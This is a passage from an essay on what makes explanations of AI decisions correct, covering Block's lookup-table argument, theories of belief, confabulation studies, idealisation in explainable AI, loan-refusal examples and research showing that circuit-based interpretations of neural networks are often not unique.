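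Block accepts that intelligent beings may work differently from humans. He imagines Martians who behave like people but whose minds follow quite different engineering principles, and says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. His argument therefore does not refute the stockbroker example, because he allows that many mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour and claims that at least one cannot.

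One reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose the person chooses from only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn and makes 30 remarks in an hour. There would be 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, possible sequences of remarks, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Dennett similarly argued that small increases in what a real system can do tend to multiply its internal complexity, so any physical device with a human range of behaviour must have some compact and flexible way of representing the world. He concluded that his definition of belief, which mentions only behaviour, in practice puts a "severe constraint" on what goes on inside a believer.

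This reply makes rich behaviour good evidence about the internal workings of any system people could actually encounter. It doesn't show that behaviour is all there is to intelligence, which is the claim Block attacked. It also doesn't help with narrow tasks, because a table of 2,000 loan decisions would fit easily on a phone. Even a system far too capable to be one giant table can contain small ones, as the memorised link from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests.

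*Behaviorism and psychologism* gives another reply, that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, rather than its inner processing. Block himself considered one limit on that behaviour, that the machine could not discuss events after its programmers finished. He answered that an intelligent castaway could not discuss recent events either. But the castaway could learn about those events from the conversation and discuss them the next week. Block's machine can reply suitably only within the hour its programmers prepared for, although he notes that they could prepare for any fixed length of time.

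Interpretationists can also change their theory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having certain beliefs is enough for having them, from a supplemented version that adds background conditions. One such condition could be that the system must not simply retrieve replies that someone else worked out. Interpretationists who add this condition would exclude Block's machine, but they would also concede his main point. Once the theory has a condition about inner causes, an interpreter who has seen only the behaviour can't be certain that an explanation is correct.

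### Beliefs as inner states

Representationalists go further and hold that a belief is an inner state that represents something and helps to cause behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote an estimate that probably most contemporary philosophers of mind accept some form of this view. They use three conditions from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The states must be capable of being true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied, and they must have causal powers. Everyday generalisations about belief and desire, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want, must also be largely true of them.

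On this view, "she refused the loan because she believed the applicant would not repay" is correct only if the loan officer had an inner state with that content and that state helped cause the refusal. The explanation can leave out the neurons, but it is still a claim about the mechanism.

Dennett thought that Fodor's followers treated two claims as one. The first, which he considered certain, is that people's behaviour follows a pattern that talk of beliefs describes. The second is that the brain contains a matching pattern, with a separate state for each belief. He expected some loose version of the second claim to prove true, since nobody had thought of another way for a brain to handle so many possibilities, but he insisted that it was a hypothesis that could be false. If it were, people could still explain one another by their beliefs.

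The agents in Smallville do not help decide between these positions. Their goals are sentences in a file that the language model reads before it plans, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find that the agents meet both Fodor's conditions and the interpretationist's. A network with no such file is a harder case, because someone has to find out whether any state inside it plays the role of a belief.

### People who give the wrong reasons

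The argument from everyday explanation depends on people being good at identifying reasons. Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about reasons, even their own. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed many experiments and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices.

In their best-known study, they asked passers-by to evaluate four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. Everyone gave reasons other than position for their choice, and virtually everyone denied that position had influenced them when asked directly, according to a lecture summary from MIT OpenCourseWare.

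Nisbett and Wilson also describe a study of people who were afraid of snakes. The participants looked at slides while listening to what they thought was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock, but not when a slide showed a snake. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not their heartbeats did. But when the researchers asked how frightened they were of snakes, the two groups' answers did not differ.

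In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions and then shifted towards the position they had argued for. When researchers asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they said their opinion had not changed.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions by using general theories about what usually causes what. Someone who is asked about stockings assumes that quality matters and position doesn't. Such answers can be right only when the true cause happens to be noticeable and plausible.

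In 2005, the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues published an experiment on "choice blindness" that made the mistake more obvious. Participants looked at pairs of photographs and chose the face they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only a minority of the swaps. When they missed one, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

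These results do not refute the pattern view, because the mistaken reasons also fail to capture the pattern. The effect of position on people's choices is a regularity in their behaviour, and the researchers found it without examining anyone's brain. "I chose this pair for its quality" wrongly implies that the person would have chosen the same pair if it had been at the other end of the table. The people who misremembered their earlier opinions were wrong about something they had written down or said. And no pattern in someone's behaviour makes it true that they chose a face they had turned down.

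However, the results weaken the argument from everyday explanation. Mrs Gardner's visitors arrive as predicted, so we can predict roughly what people will do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. But this may be a much worse way to identify why someone chose one option over a similar one, which is what a refused loan applicant usually wants to know. A loan officer could sincerely cite missed payments when the applicant's postcode had made the difference. To detect this, someone would have to compare the officer's decisions about applicants who differed only in their postcodes.

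The snake study is harder for interpretationists. The participants approached the snake as if they were less afraid, but said they were just as afraid as before. Dennett accepted that when people seem to contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. A representationalist would say there is a fact, and that it depends on which inner state moved them towards the snake.

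### Looking for beliefs inside an AI system

The philosopher David Chalmers combines elements of both views in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposes explaining AI systems by their propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, goals and estimates of probability, and using evidence about their internal computation to find out which attitudes they have. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside". Someone can believe a proposition, want it to be true or merely suppose it, and each of these attitudes leads to different behaviour.

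The distinction between a system's beliefs and its goals matters for lending. As Chalmers notes, a system might believe that lenders often refuse people from a certain group, or it might have the goal of refusing them. Finding the concepts "loan", "refusal" and the group's name active inside the system would not show which.

His long-term aim is a "thought log" that records a system's most important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move. An ideal log would also show which attitudes led to which others, and which internal mechanisms were responsible. This would give the chess player the kind of explanation she gets from the intentional stance, along with evidence that the computer had gone through those steps.

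Chalmers traces the idea to a disagreement between two philosophers in the 1970s. Donald Davidson wanted to work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone. David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use every physical fact about the person, including facts about the brain. Nobody has that much information about a brain, but researchers can record nearly everything that happens inside a neural network.

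They would still need to know which internal states count as which beliefs. Chalmers draws on two ideas from existing theories. The first is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a state that reliably occurs when cats are present could represent cats. The second is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. A study of a network trained on the board game Othello found both kinds of evidence. Researchers could read from the network's activations whether a given square held a black or a white piece. When they changed those activations to indicate the other colour, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

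Researchers edited a language model so that it would say the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when they gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who saw only the travel advice would have credited the model with a belief that it held at best in part. More behavioural tests could have exposed this mistake without examining the model's internals, so the example supports interpreting behaviour carefully as much as it supports requiring an explanation to match the internal mechanism.

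Chalmers does not claim that a log of a system's attitudes would be the only correct explanation of it. He thinks a description of the algorithm will often predict outputs better than the log, but may be too complicated for people to understand, may miss generalisations and won't explain why the system acted as it did. Unlike Fodor's followers, he does not require a separate sentence-like state for each belief. On his view, a network could have an attitude even if its designers had not built it around beliefs and goals.

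The proposal is still far from practical use. The methods Chalmers reviewed for finding whole propositions mostly test for ones a researcher has already thought of, and they work better for beliefs than for goals. If a lender's network had learned the goal of refusing loans to a group that nobody suspected it of treating differently, these methods would probably miss that goal.

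## The view that correctness depends on what the explanation is for

Chalmers thinks that a log of a system's attitudes would suit some questions and a description of its algorithm would suit others. Explanatory pluralists hold the more general view that scientists often need several models of the same thing, each suited to a different aim, and that none of these is the one correct explanation.

Williams and colleagues apply pluralism to neural networks. Studying the inside of a network requires dividing it into parts, and researchers often describe this as a search for its "true" features. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's activations down into features, but how many it finds and how fine-grained they are depend on choices the researchers make. Williams and colleagues argue that there may be no single right division, while many researchers take this dependence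 as a sign that they haven't found it yet. Williams and colleagues would judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so a division can still fail if its predictions are wrong. The best division for controlling a network's outputs may not be the best for detecting deception.

*Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) gives the example of a cheetah that runs at 120 km/h. A biologist could explain its speed by its muscles, by the fast prey it hunts or by the species it descends from. All three explanations are true, and which one is best depends on who is asking and why. A pluralist of this kind therefore doesn't have to accept any falsehoods. The claim that a purpose can make a false statement acceptable is more controversial.

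### Good explanations and correct ones

Nyrup and Robinson define a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience information that lets them draw the inferences they need for a certain purpose. A man who says he understands his fridge may mean only that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he may say he doesn't understand it, because he now wants to repair it.

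Nyrup and Robinson apply the definition to a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness. The model is a simple formula with nine inputs, and its developers called it interpretable. Nyrup and Robinson agree that neuroscientists can understand it well enough to use it in further research. But a doctor deciding whether to use it at a hospital with different patients needs to know whether the same patterns of brain activity will predict recovery there. Depression, antidepressants and experience of meditation can affect some of that activity, and the doctor could know the whole formula without knowing how much these factors matter.

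This account describes what makes an explanation good, which may differ from what makes it correct. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes the correct answer to a question from a good answer to give a particular audience. A correct answer can be a bad one to give a child who can't follow it. Anyone who argues that correctness depends on purpose has to show that a purpose can affect whether an answer is right, as well as whether it is helpful.

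### Useful falsehoods

The best evidence for this view comes from idealisations, which are deliberate simplifications that are strictly false but serve a stated purpose. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its temperature T and the amount of gas n, where R is a constant. Physicists can derive it by assuming that gas particles take up no space and don't attract each other, which isn't true of any real gas.

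The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation give pressures that differ by less than half a percent. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 25% higher.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, explains why physicists keep using the ideal gas law even though they have more accurate laws. At low pressure and high temperature, the forces between particles barely affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related. This is obvious when the law leaves those forces out, but hard to see in a more accurate equation.

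In *True Enough*, Elgin (2004) calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods". They depart from the facts but are true enough for their purpose. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, quotes a later passage in which Elgin says a model may be true enough because it is approximately true, false only in irrelevant respects, or false only in cases "we do not care about". The last condition needs care because System A's formula is false of System C only for applicants from one postcode, and those cases matter a great deal to them.

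Páez uses two examples to test whether a false explanation can still provide understanding. Someone who thinks vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring, does not understand why it burned down. But an engineer who uses Newton's physics to explain why a bridge collapsed may well understand the collapse, even though the theory is strictly false. Páez concludes that understanding why something happened doesn't always require a literally true account. The examples also suggest a limit, since the errors in Newton's theory are far too small to matter for a bridge, whereas the story about vandals gets the cause of the fire wrong.

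Le Bihan reads Elgin as claiming only that falsehoods help people reach truths that a model contains. On that reading, the ideal gas law gives understanding because of what it gets right.

### Fleisher's defence of imperfect explanations

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) uses idealisation to answer critics such as Rudin. He agrees with them that a simpler model built to explain an AI system works differently from that system and sometimes gives different outputs. But he denies that this makes the simpler model a mere rationalisation, because the ideal gas law also misdescribes how a gas works and makes some wrong predictions.

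His main example is LIME, a feature attribution method. To explain a refused loan, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application and records the original model's output for each. It then fits a simple formula to these outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real application. The formula shows which inputs most affect the model's output for applications similar to that one.

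Fleisher identifies three ways in which such a formula resembles a scientific idealisation. It is simple enough for people to follow, it flags unimportant inputs by setting their influence to zero, and it ignores some real influences so that people can focus on the ones they are interested in. Biologists also ignore real influences when they study why vampire bats share food. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which is false of bats, but this isolates the long-term benefit of returning favours.

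Fleisher acknowledges that these resemblances don't prove that a particular formula is any good, and he notes that different methods often disagree about which inputs mattered. He thinks people should judge explanations of AI as they judge other scientific models, by evidence such as successful predictions. His argument therefore refutes only the claim that a simplified second model can never give much understanding.

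Sullivan adds a stricter test, based on a theory of idealisation in which a model may distort only what makes no difference to the result. One check is to remove the inputs that an explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the decision stays the same. Suppose someone uses A's formula to explain C's decisions. Removing the postcode changes nothing for the original applicant. But an applicant from the refused postcode with a score of 35 would get the loan without it, so the formula distorts something that mattered in her case. Sullivan finds that LIME and other leading methods often risk failing such tests.

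### One refusal and three questions

Suppose a lender builds a system that looks up each applicant in System B's table and then applies System C's postcode check. It refuses the applicant with an income of 40 and 3 missed payments, who lives outside the refused postcode. She wants to know how to get a loan, an engineer wants to repair the system, and an auditor wants to know whether it discriminates. Each of them could safely believe some false statements about the system.

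| False statement | Applicant | Engineer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The system calculates a score" | Harmless, because the table gives the same answers | Harmful, because there is no penalty to adjust | Harmless for comparing who gets a loan |
| "The system ignores postcodes" | Harmless unless she moves | Harmful if the fault is in the postcode check | Harmful, because it hides what she is looking for |
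| "Income can rise while everything else stays the same" | Harmful if a better-paid job means moving to the refused postcode | Harmless, because the system accepts any combination of inputs | Harmless for testing the system with invented applications |
| "Her income is below the minimum" | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |

The statement about rising incomes illustrates Sullivan's distinction between explaining a model's decision and advising someone how to get a different one. The explanation has to fit the model, but the advice also has to fit the world, where changing one thing often changes others. Likewise, "one fewer missed payment would have changed the result" is true but may be poor advice, because the applicant can't undo a missed payment and can only wait for it to drop off her record.

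The auditor can tolerate small errors in a formula that approximates the system, but only if they don't fall mainly on one group. Sullivan describes a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution with this problem. To save computation, its developers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. They later dropped the assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms. Such an assumption might barely affect an estimate of total pollution, but it could badly mislead anyone deciding who was responsible.

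The engineer needs the most accurate account of how the system works inside, but even she doesn't need every detail. She can treat the table as a perfect list and ignore how the computer stores it, unless the fault is in the storage.

### Does a purpose excuse any convenient story?

If correctness depends on purpose, a lender might seem free to choose a purpose that suits it, such as getting refused applicants to leave without complaining. The explanation "Your income is below our minimum" would serve that purpose well, since it sounds impersonal and leaves little to argue about.

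Nyrup and Robinson consider an extreme example of this problem. An AI system predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma, and the patient's relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. Nyrup and Robinson accept that an account of the positions of the stars could be a good explanation if its only purpose were to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, whether or not it is true. But they argue that people almost always want some accuracy too, and that giving relatives only a coherent story would be paternalistic and perhaps manipulative. They think critics should object to the purpose itself.

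This reply lets critics object to the astrologer on moral grounds, but it also shows why serving a purpose can't be enough to make an explanation correct. The story about the stars may comfort the relatives, but it is false in every respect that bears on the prediction.

A better reply is that an explanation's purpose determines which question it has to answer, but whether the answer is right still depends on the facts. This fits Sullivan's rule about idealisation. Once the purpose is stated, the explanation must be accurate about every cause that makes a difference to that purpose, and it may simplify or distort the rest.

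The lender's remark fails this test. The applicant wants to know what would get her a loan. If she believed the remark, she would think a better record couldn't help her, and she might not reapply when one of her missed payments dropped off her record. Telling her that the system "scored" her is also false, but it wouldn't lead her to make a wrong decision.

Even if the lender says its purpose is to calm the applicant, that purpose can't determine which causes it may misreport, because calming someone is not a question about how the system reached its decision. Nyrup and Robinson similarly describe misleading explanations as parasitic on honest ones. Explanations can mislead people only because people expect them to improve their understanding, just as lies depend on the expectation that speakers tell the truth. Fleisher also holds that when a lender cites a low income to justify a refusal,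 income must really have driven the decision.

### Who chooses the purpose

This reply doesn't prevent a lender from choosing a legitimate purpose that happens to hide something. Suppose its system deducts 10 points from everyone in one postcode. An applicant there with an income of 45 and 2 missed payments scores 45 − 10 − 10 = 25, so the system refuses her. The lender truthfully tells her that an income of 50 would have been enough, so she knows how to get a loan. But without the postcode deduction she would have scored 35 and got the loan on her existing income. She would probably want to know that, especially if most people in the postcode belonged to one ethnic group.

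Sullivan warns that explanations designed to give people useful advice can mask bias in this way. She doesn't object to such advice if the lender makes clear that it doesn't explain why the system made its decision. She cites a proposal to call it a recommendation, so the applicant would at least know that there may be more to find out.

People who produce explanations often have aims of their own. For *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanation methods. Of these, 58.8% had aimed to increase trust and 8.8% to comply with regulations. When asked how they had checked faithfulness, 23.5% said they hadn't or had assumed it. The sample is small, and wanting to increase trust is not a sign of dishonesty. But false explanations can also increase trust, so increased trust is a poor test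 of correctness. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to define explanations by their purpose, but they consider faithfulness necessary in most cases.

Letting the affected person choose the purpose would be fairer, but someone who doesn't know that her postcode lowered her score by 10 points won't ask about it. Nyrup and Robinson take the purpose from the conversation about whether the system is explainable, rather than from what either side wants, and they allow the people in that conversation to argue about what the audience *should* be able to do. A regulator could therefore say that applicants should be able to detect unfair treatment, even if neither the lender nor the applicant had raised it. Their framework makes this disagreement explicit but doesn't settle it, so someone still has to defend the choice of purpose on moral or legal grounds.

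### What still divides this view from the mechanism view

The two views partly agree. Craver accepts that the right amount of detail depends on the question, and Williams and colleagues see causal abstraction as a way to make pluralism precise, since it allows descriptions of a network at several levels. A mechanist can also accept many idealisations by restating them as true claims. For example, instead of saying falsely that gas particles don't attract each other, a mechanist can say that their attraction makes almost no difference at low pressure.

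The engineer needs almost the same kind of explanation whichever view she holds, because she can rely on an explanation for repairs only if it accurately describes the system's internals at the level where she works.

Mechanists and defenders of the purpose view disagree about the applicant. "Each missed payment was weighed at 5" is false of System B, but it too can be restated truthfully, as a rate of exchange between missed payments and income. To a mechanist, the restatement only describes B's behaviour. On the purpose view, the restatement is a correct explanation for the applicant, because she can change only her inputs.

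Ayonrinde and Jaburi also disagree with pluralists about why usefulness matters. They first require an explanation to meet their conditions for describing a real mechanism, and only then compare it with its rivals. In that comparison, they count usefulness in practical tasks as one of several signs that an explanation is true. Pluralists think usefulness is part of what makes one way of dividing a network into parts better than another.

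Páez shows that someone can start from the purpose of an explanation and still reach a view close to the mechanists'. He thinks that understanding a single decision requires some grasp of how the model works, even if only through a simplified model whose limits are made clear. In his view, someone who knows only how outputs vary with inputs is trusting the system like an oracle. He worries mainly that patterns in past data may not hold in the future. An applicant who plans to reapply next year has a similar reason to want to know more than the pattern, because the lender may have changed its table by then.

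## Whether a network has one mechanism for an explanation to match

Anyone who requires an explanation to match the mechanism assumes that investigators can work out which account of the mechanism is right. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. The weights in the lender's formula are not identifiable from its decisions because the decisions determine only the ratio of the weights. Mechanists hope to do better by testing what happens inside a network, but more than one account might pass their tests.

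### Every explanation of a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check candidate explanations exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned the logical function XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

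Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that can do the task with everything else removed. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit by deciding which activations of each neuron count as 0 and which count as 1. This leaves room for choice, for example when a neuron adds the two inputs.

| Inputs | Activation | Reading if 1 starts above 0.5 | Reading if 1 starts above 1.5 |
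|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron seems to compute whether either input is 1 with the lower threshold, and whether both are with the higher one. The readings of all the neurons in a circuit must also be consistent with each other, which rules out many combinations. Even so, the circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations across all circuits.

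Two explanations can therefore conflict about where in the network the computation happens, because they identify different circuits. Even if they identify the same circuit, they can conflict about what it computes at each step.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching the network for its steps by swapping internal states. They tried only two algorithms for XOR. Both passed every swap, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to the network's neurons.

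When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number but still left far more than one. These are toy networks, so the result may not apply to useful ones. However, one larger network, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

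### Rival circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for more than one circuit that could complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections and found a second. Both circuits always preferred the right name. Each used less than 4% of the network's connections (1,158 and 1,289), and they shared only 96. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that explanations are also not unique in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

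It is less clear that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and ran everything else, GPT-2 did no better than guessing, even though it still had 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Either the second circuit depends heavily on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit when both are running. A circuit's success in isolation is therefore weak evidence about how the whole network reaches its answer.

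Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits for this task. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20, but those 11 alone gave the right answer more than 90% of the time, which is some evidence of a common core. The researchers nonetheless deny that any connection is essential. When they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, they found working circuits that avoided the three most important connections.

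### Which neurons change the answer

Researchers often support an explanation by altering a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined how much of such a group is necessary. Three small language models answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate step is Simba, and the answer is Scar.

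For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of twelve neurons. Changing the preferred answer rarely required all twelve. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4, 7 or 8 neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

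Such alternatives were more common when the right answer had only a small lead over the intermediate one. They existed in 13 of those 15 cases, but in only 4 of the 13 cases where the lead was large. This makes sense, because a small push is enough to decide between two nearly tied answers, and many groups of neurons can supply it. But the pattern is tentative, because Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and large leads after seeing some of the results, and the two groups contain different questions.

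These results also affect how to read the experiment in which Claude answered "Sacramento" after researchers replaced its Texas features with California ones. The experiment shows that those features can change the answer, but not that they are the only ones that can.

### When the mapping does the work

To swap one of an algorithm's variables, researchers have to find it inside the network, which often spreads a single piece of information across many neurons. They therefore translate the activations into a new set of numbers, swap one of those numbers, and translate the result back. A simple translation might replace two neurons' activations with their sum and difference. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be.

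Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof assumes fairly mild conditions, mainly that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, that every layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

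The earlier example of adding three numbers helps show why. Suppose a network adds all three at once, but a researcher claims that it adds the first two and then the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network has activations that no other input produces. A complicated enough translation can identify the input from these activations and give 3 as the "sum of the first two". The researcher then replaces this 3 with a 9. The translation supplies the activations that the network would have for 4, 5 and 3, and the network outputs 12, as the explanation predicts. The false explanation passes the test because the translation did the arithmetic. Another translation could make the same network seem to add the last two numbers first.

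Sutter and colleagues also showed that such translations can be learned in practice. They used language models and a task like the one about John and Mary, and tested an algorithm that keeps track of the order in which the names appear. With a sufficiently complicated translation, the algorithm passed 100% of swaps even in models whose connections were still random and which could not do the task. Passing the test with such a translation therefore doesn't show what a network has learned.

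But when Sutter and colleagues tested one of the translations on names that had not appeared in its training examples, it did badly. It had learned how to handle particular names instead of finding something in the model that worked for names in general.

### Features and replacement models

Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder make a similar choice when they decide how many features it will list. With a short list, a lender's network might seem to have one feature for missed payments. With a longer list, that feature might split into one for missed mortgage payments and another for missed card payments. This is called feature splitting.

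Splitting is harmless if the narrow features add up to the broad one, since the two lists then describe the network at different levels of detail. It is a bigger problem if the lists divide cases in incompatible ways. In either case, the claim that a network has "a feature for missed payments" depends partly on the length of the list.

A further problem is that attribution graphs, like the one that linked Dallas to Texas and Austin, trace the steps of a "replacement model", in which more readable components stand in for parts of the original network (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Training makes these components approximate the outputs of the parts they replace, but they may compute them differently, just as System A's formula gives the same answers as System B's table. Experiments on the original network confirmed the main steps of the Dallas graph, but such experiments leave many of a graph's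 smaller links unchecked.

### Is there a fact to match?

A sceptic might conclude from this that there is no fact about which algorithm a network follows. In an earlier version of this debate, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that simple theories of computation are trivial, because they imply that almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, regard the theorem about unlimited translations as an even stronger argument of this kind.

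The sceptical conclusion goes too far. The result on untrained models is troubling because those models obviously don't follow an algorithm for the task, so the test got a fact wrong. A sceptic who thinks there are no facts about whether a network follows an algorithm can't explain what the mistake was. The network's activations and the effects of changing them are also facts, and every proposed explanation makes claims about them.

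A more modest response is that several explanations can be true at once. A neuron that adds two inputs carries information about whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. The two readings in the table conflict only if we assume that the neuron represents a single yes-or-no answer. Similarly, Claude had both a two-step route from Dallas to Austin and a shortcut. Chen and colleagues likewise consider each of their circuits to be one of many valid ways to carry out the task.

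This response works for claims that a network has a certain route to its answer, but not for claims that the route is the only one. It also doesn't help with the false explanation of the network that adds three numbers at once. That network has no step that adds just the first two, no matter how many swaps the explanation passes under a clever translation.

Some explanations that seem to compete may also be the same explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a study in which circuits with different structures performed the same computation. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. To apply this definition, they vary the parts of each network that play no role in the task, then compare how the resulting variants represent the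 same inputs.

They tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some networks sorted the list first, while others counted to detect duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks that sorted had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another, but only 0.01 to those that counted. The method separated the two approaches without a description of either. However, it requires knowing which parts of a network don't matter for the task, and people who favour different circuits may disagree about that.

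### Can stricter tests leave one explanation?

Many researchers would rather make the tests harder to pass. One way is to prefer the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues found that this did not single out one explanation in their networks. They also doubt that anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it involves one more neuron.

Another idea is to allow only simple translations, such as sums and differences of activations. This blocks the general proof, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues found in *Parasite Features* (2026) that false explanations can still pass. They made it look as if a language model used the gender of a sentence's subject to choose between "is" and "are". The model's activations differed for male and female subjects, and a separate pattern in the activations controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. The translation connected the two,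 so swapping the gender changed the verb, although the model normally makes no such connection.

*Parasite Features* reports the same problem with a more believable explanation. When people add 27 and 64, they add 7 and 4 to get 11, write down 1 and carry 1. Researchers had suggested that a language model might also keep track of whether to carry. If so, replacing "carry" with "don't carry" should change its answer from 91 to 81. The paper describes a simple translation that was good at producing such changes. But deleting the part of the activations that the translation used only lowered the model's accuracy on sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. Models can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so this isn't conclusive, but it is strong evidence that the model was not relying on that part to add.

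Combining tests can reveal flaws in explanations that pass a single test. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes checking whether a circuit is specific to its task. For some kinds of circuit, removing one task's circuit harmed performance on an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that in one case, adding interventions on single components is enough to make the explanation unique, but nobody has shown this for large models in general.

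Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest judging explanations by how well they predict behaviour in new situations. They imagine a child who sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the shapes match in the same way as the faces. If she compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A translation that works only for familiar names fails this kind of test.

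They accept that a network may count as implementing an algorithm even under a very complicated translation, but think that such a claim may explain little. They also expect the right restrictions to differ between systems and tasks. This concedes something to pluralism, because someone has to decide which new situations an explanation should cover. After that decision, though, the network's behaviour determines whether the explanation's predictions are right.

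### Most candidates still fail

The tests are stricter than the large number of surviving explanations can make them seem. A network the size of the one that learned XOR has more than 10,000 possible circuits in which every neuron has both an input and an output. The 85 that worked are less than 1% of these.

Yavuz also found a group of neurons that passed several common tests but failed a stricter one. In a model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The model relied on these neurons for something, but there was no sign that they held facts about particular capitals.

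An explanation of a refused loan can still be wrong even if the network has many valid circuits. "Your income is below our minimum" is false whichever circuit someone picks, because it gets the lender's decisions wrong. People can also rely on whatever is common to all the explanations that haven't been ruled out, without knowing which one is best.

When several explanations remain, someone with an interest in the outcome could choose the one that suits them. *Explanation Multiplicity* warns that evidence from circuits may not hold when researchers make reasonable changes to their analysis. Suppose a network has learned System C's rule, and the lender tests possible circuits only on past applicants. Circuits with and without the postcode check would both reproduce every one of those decisions. The lender could truthfully report that the circuit without the check was 100% accurate on its records.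 An auditor who added applications from the refused postcode to the test would see that circuit fail.

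## What explanations computed from inputs and outputs can establish

Testing a circuit requires access to a network's internal states, which a refused applicant never has and an auditor often lacks. Many popular explanation methods don't need this access because they only submit inputs to a system and compare the outputs.

### Dividing up a score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best known of these methods, a feature attribution method named SHAP. SHAP takes the difference between the system's output for one person and its average output, and divides that difference among the person's inputs.

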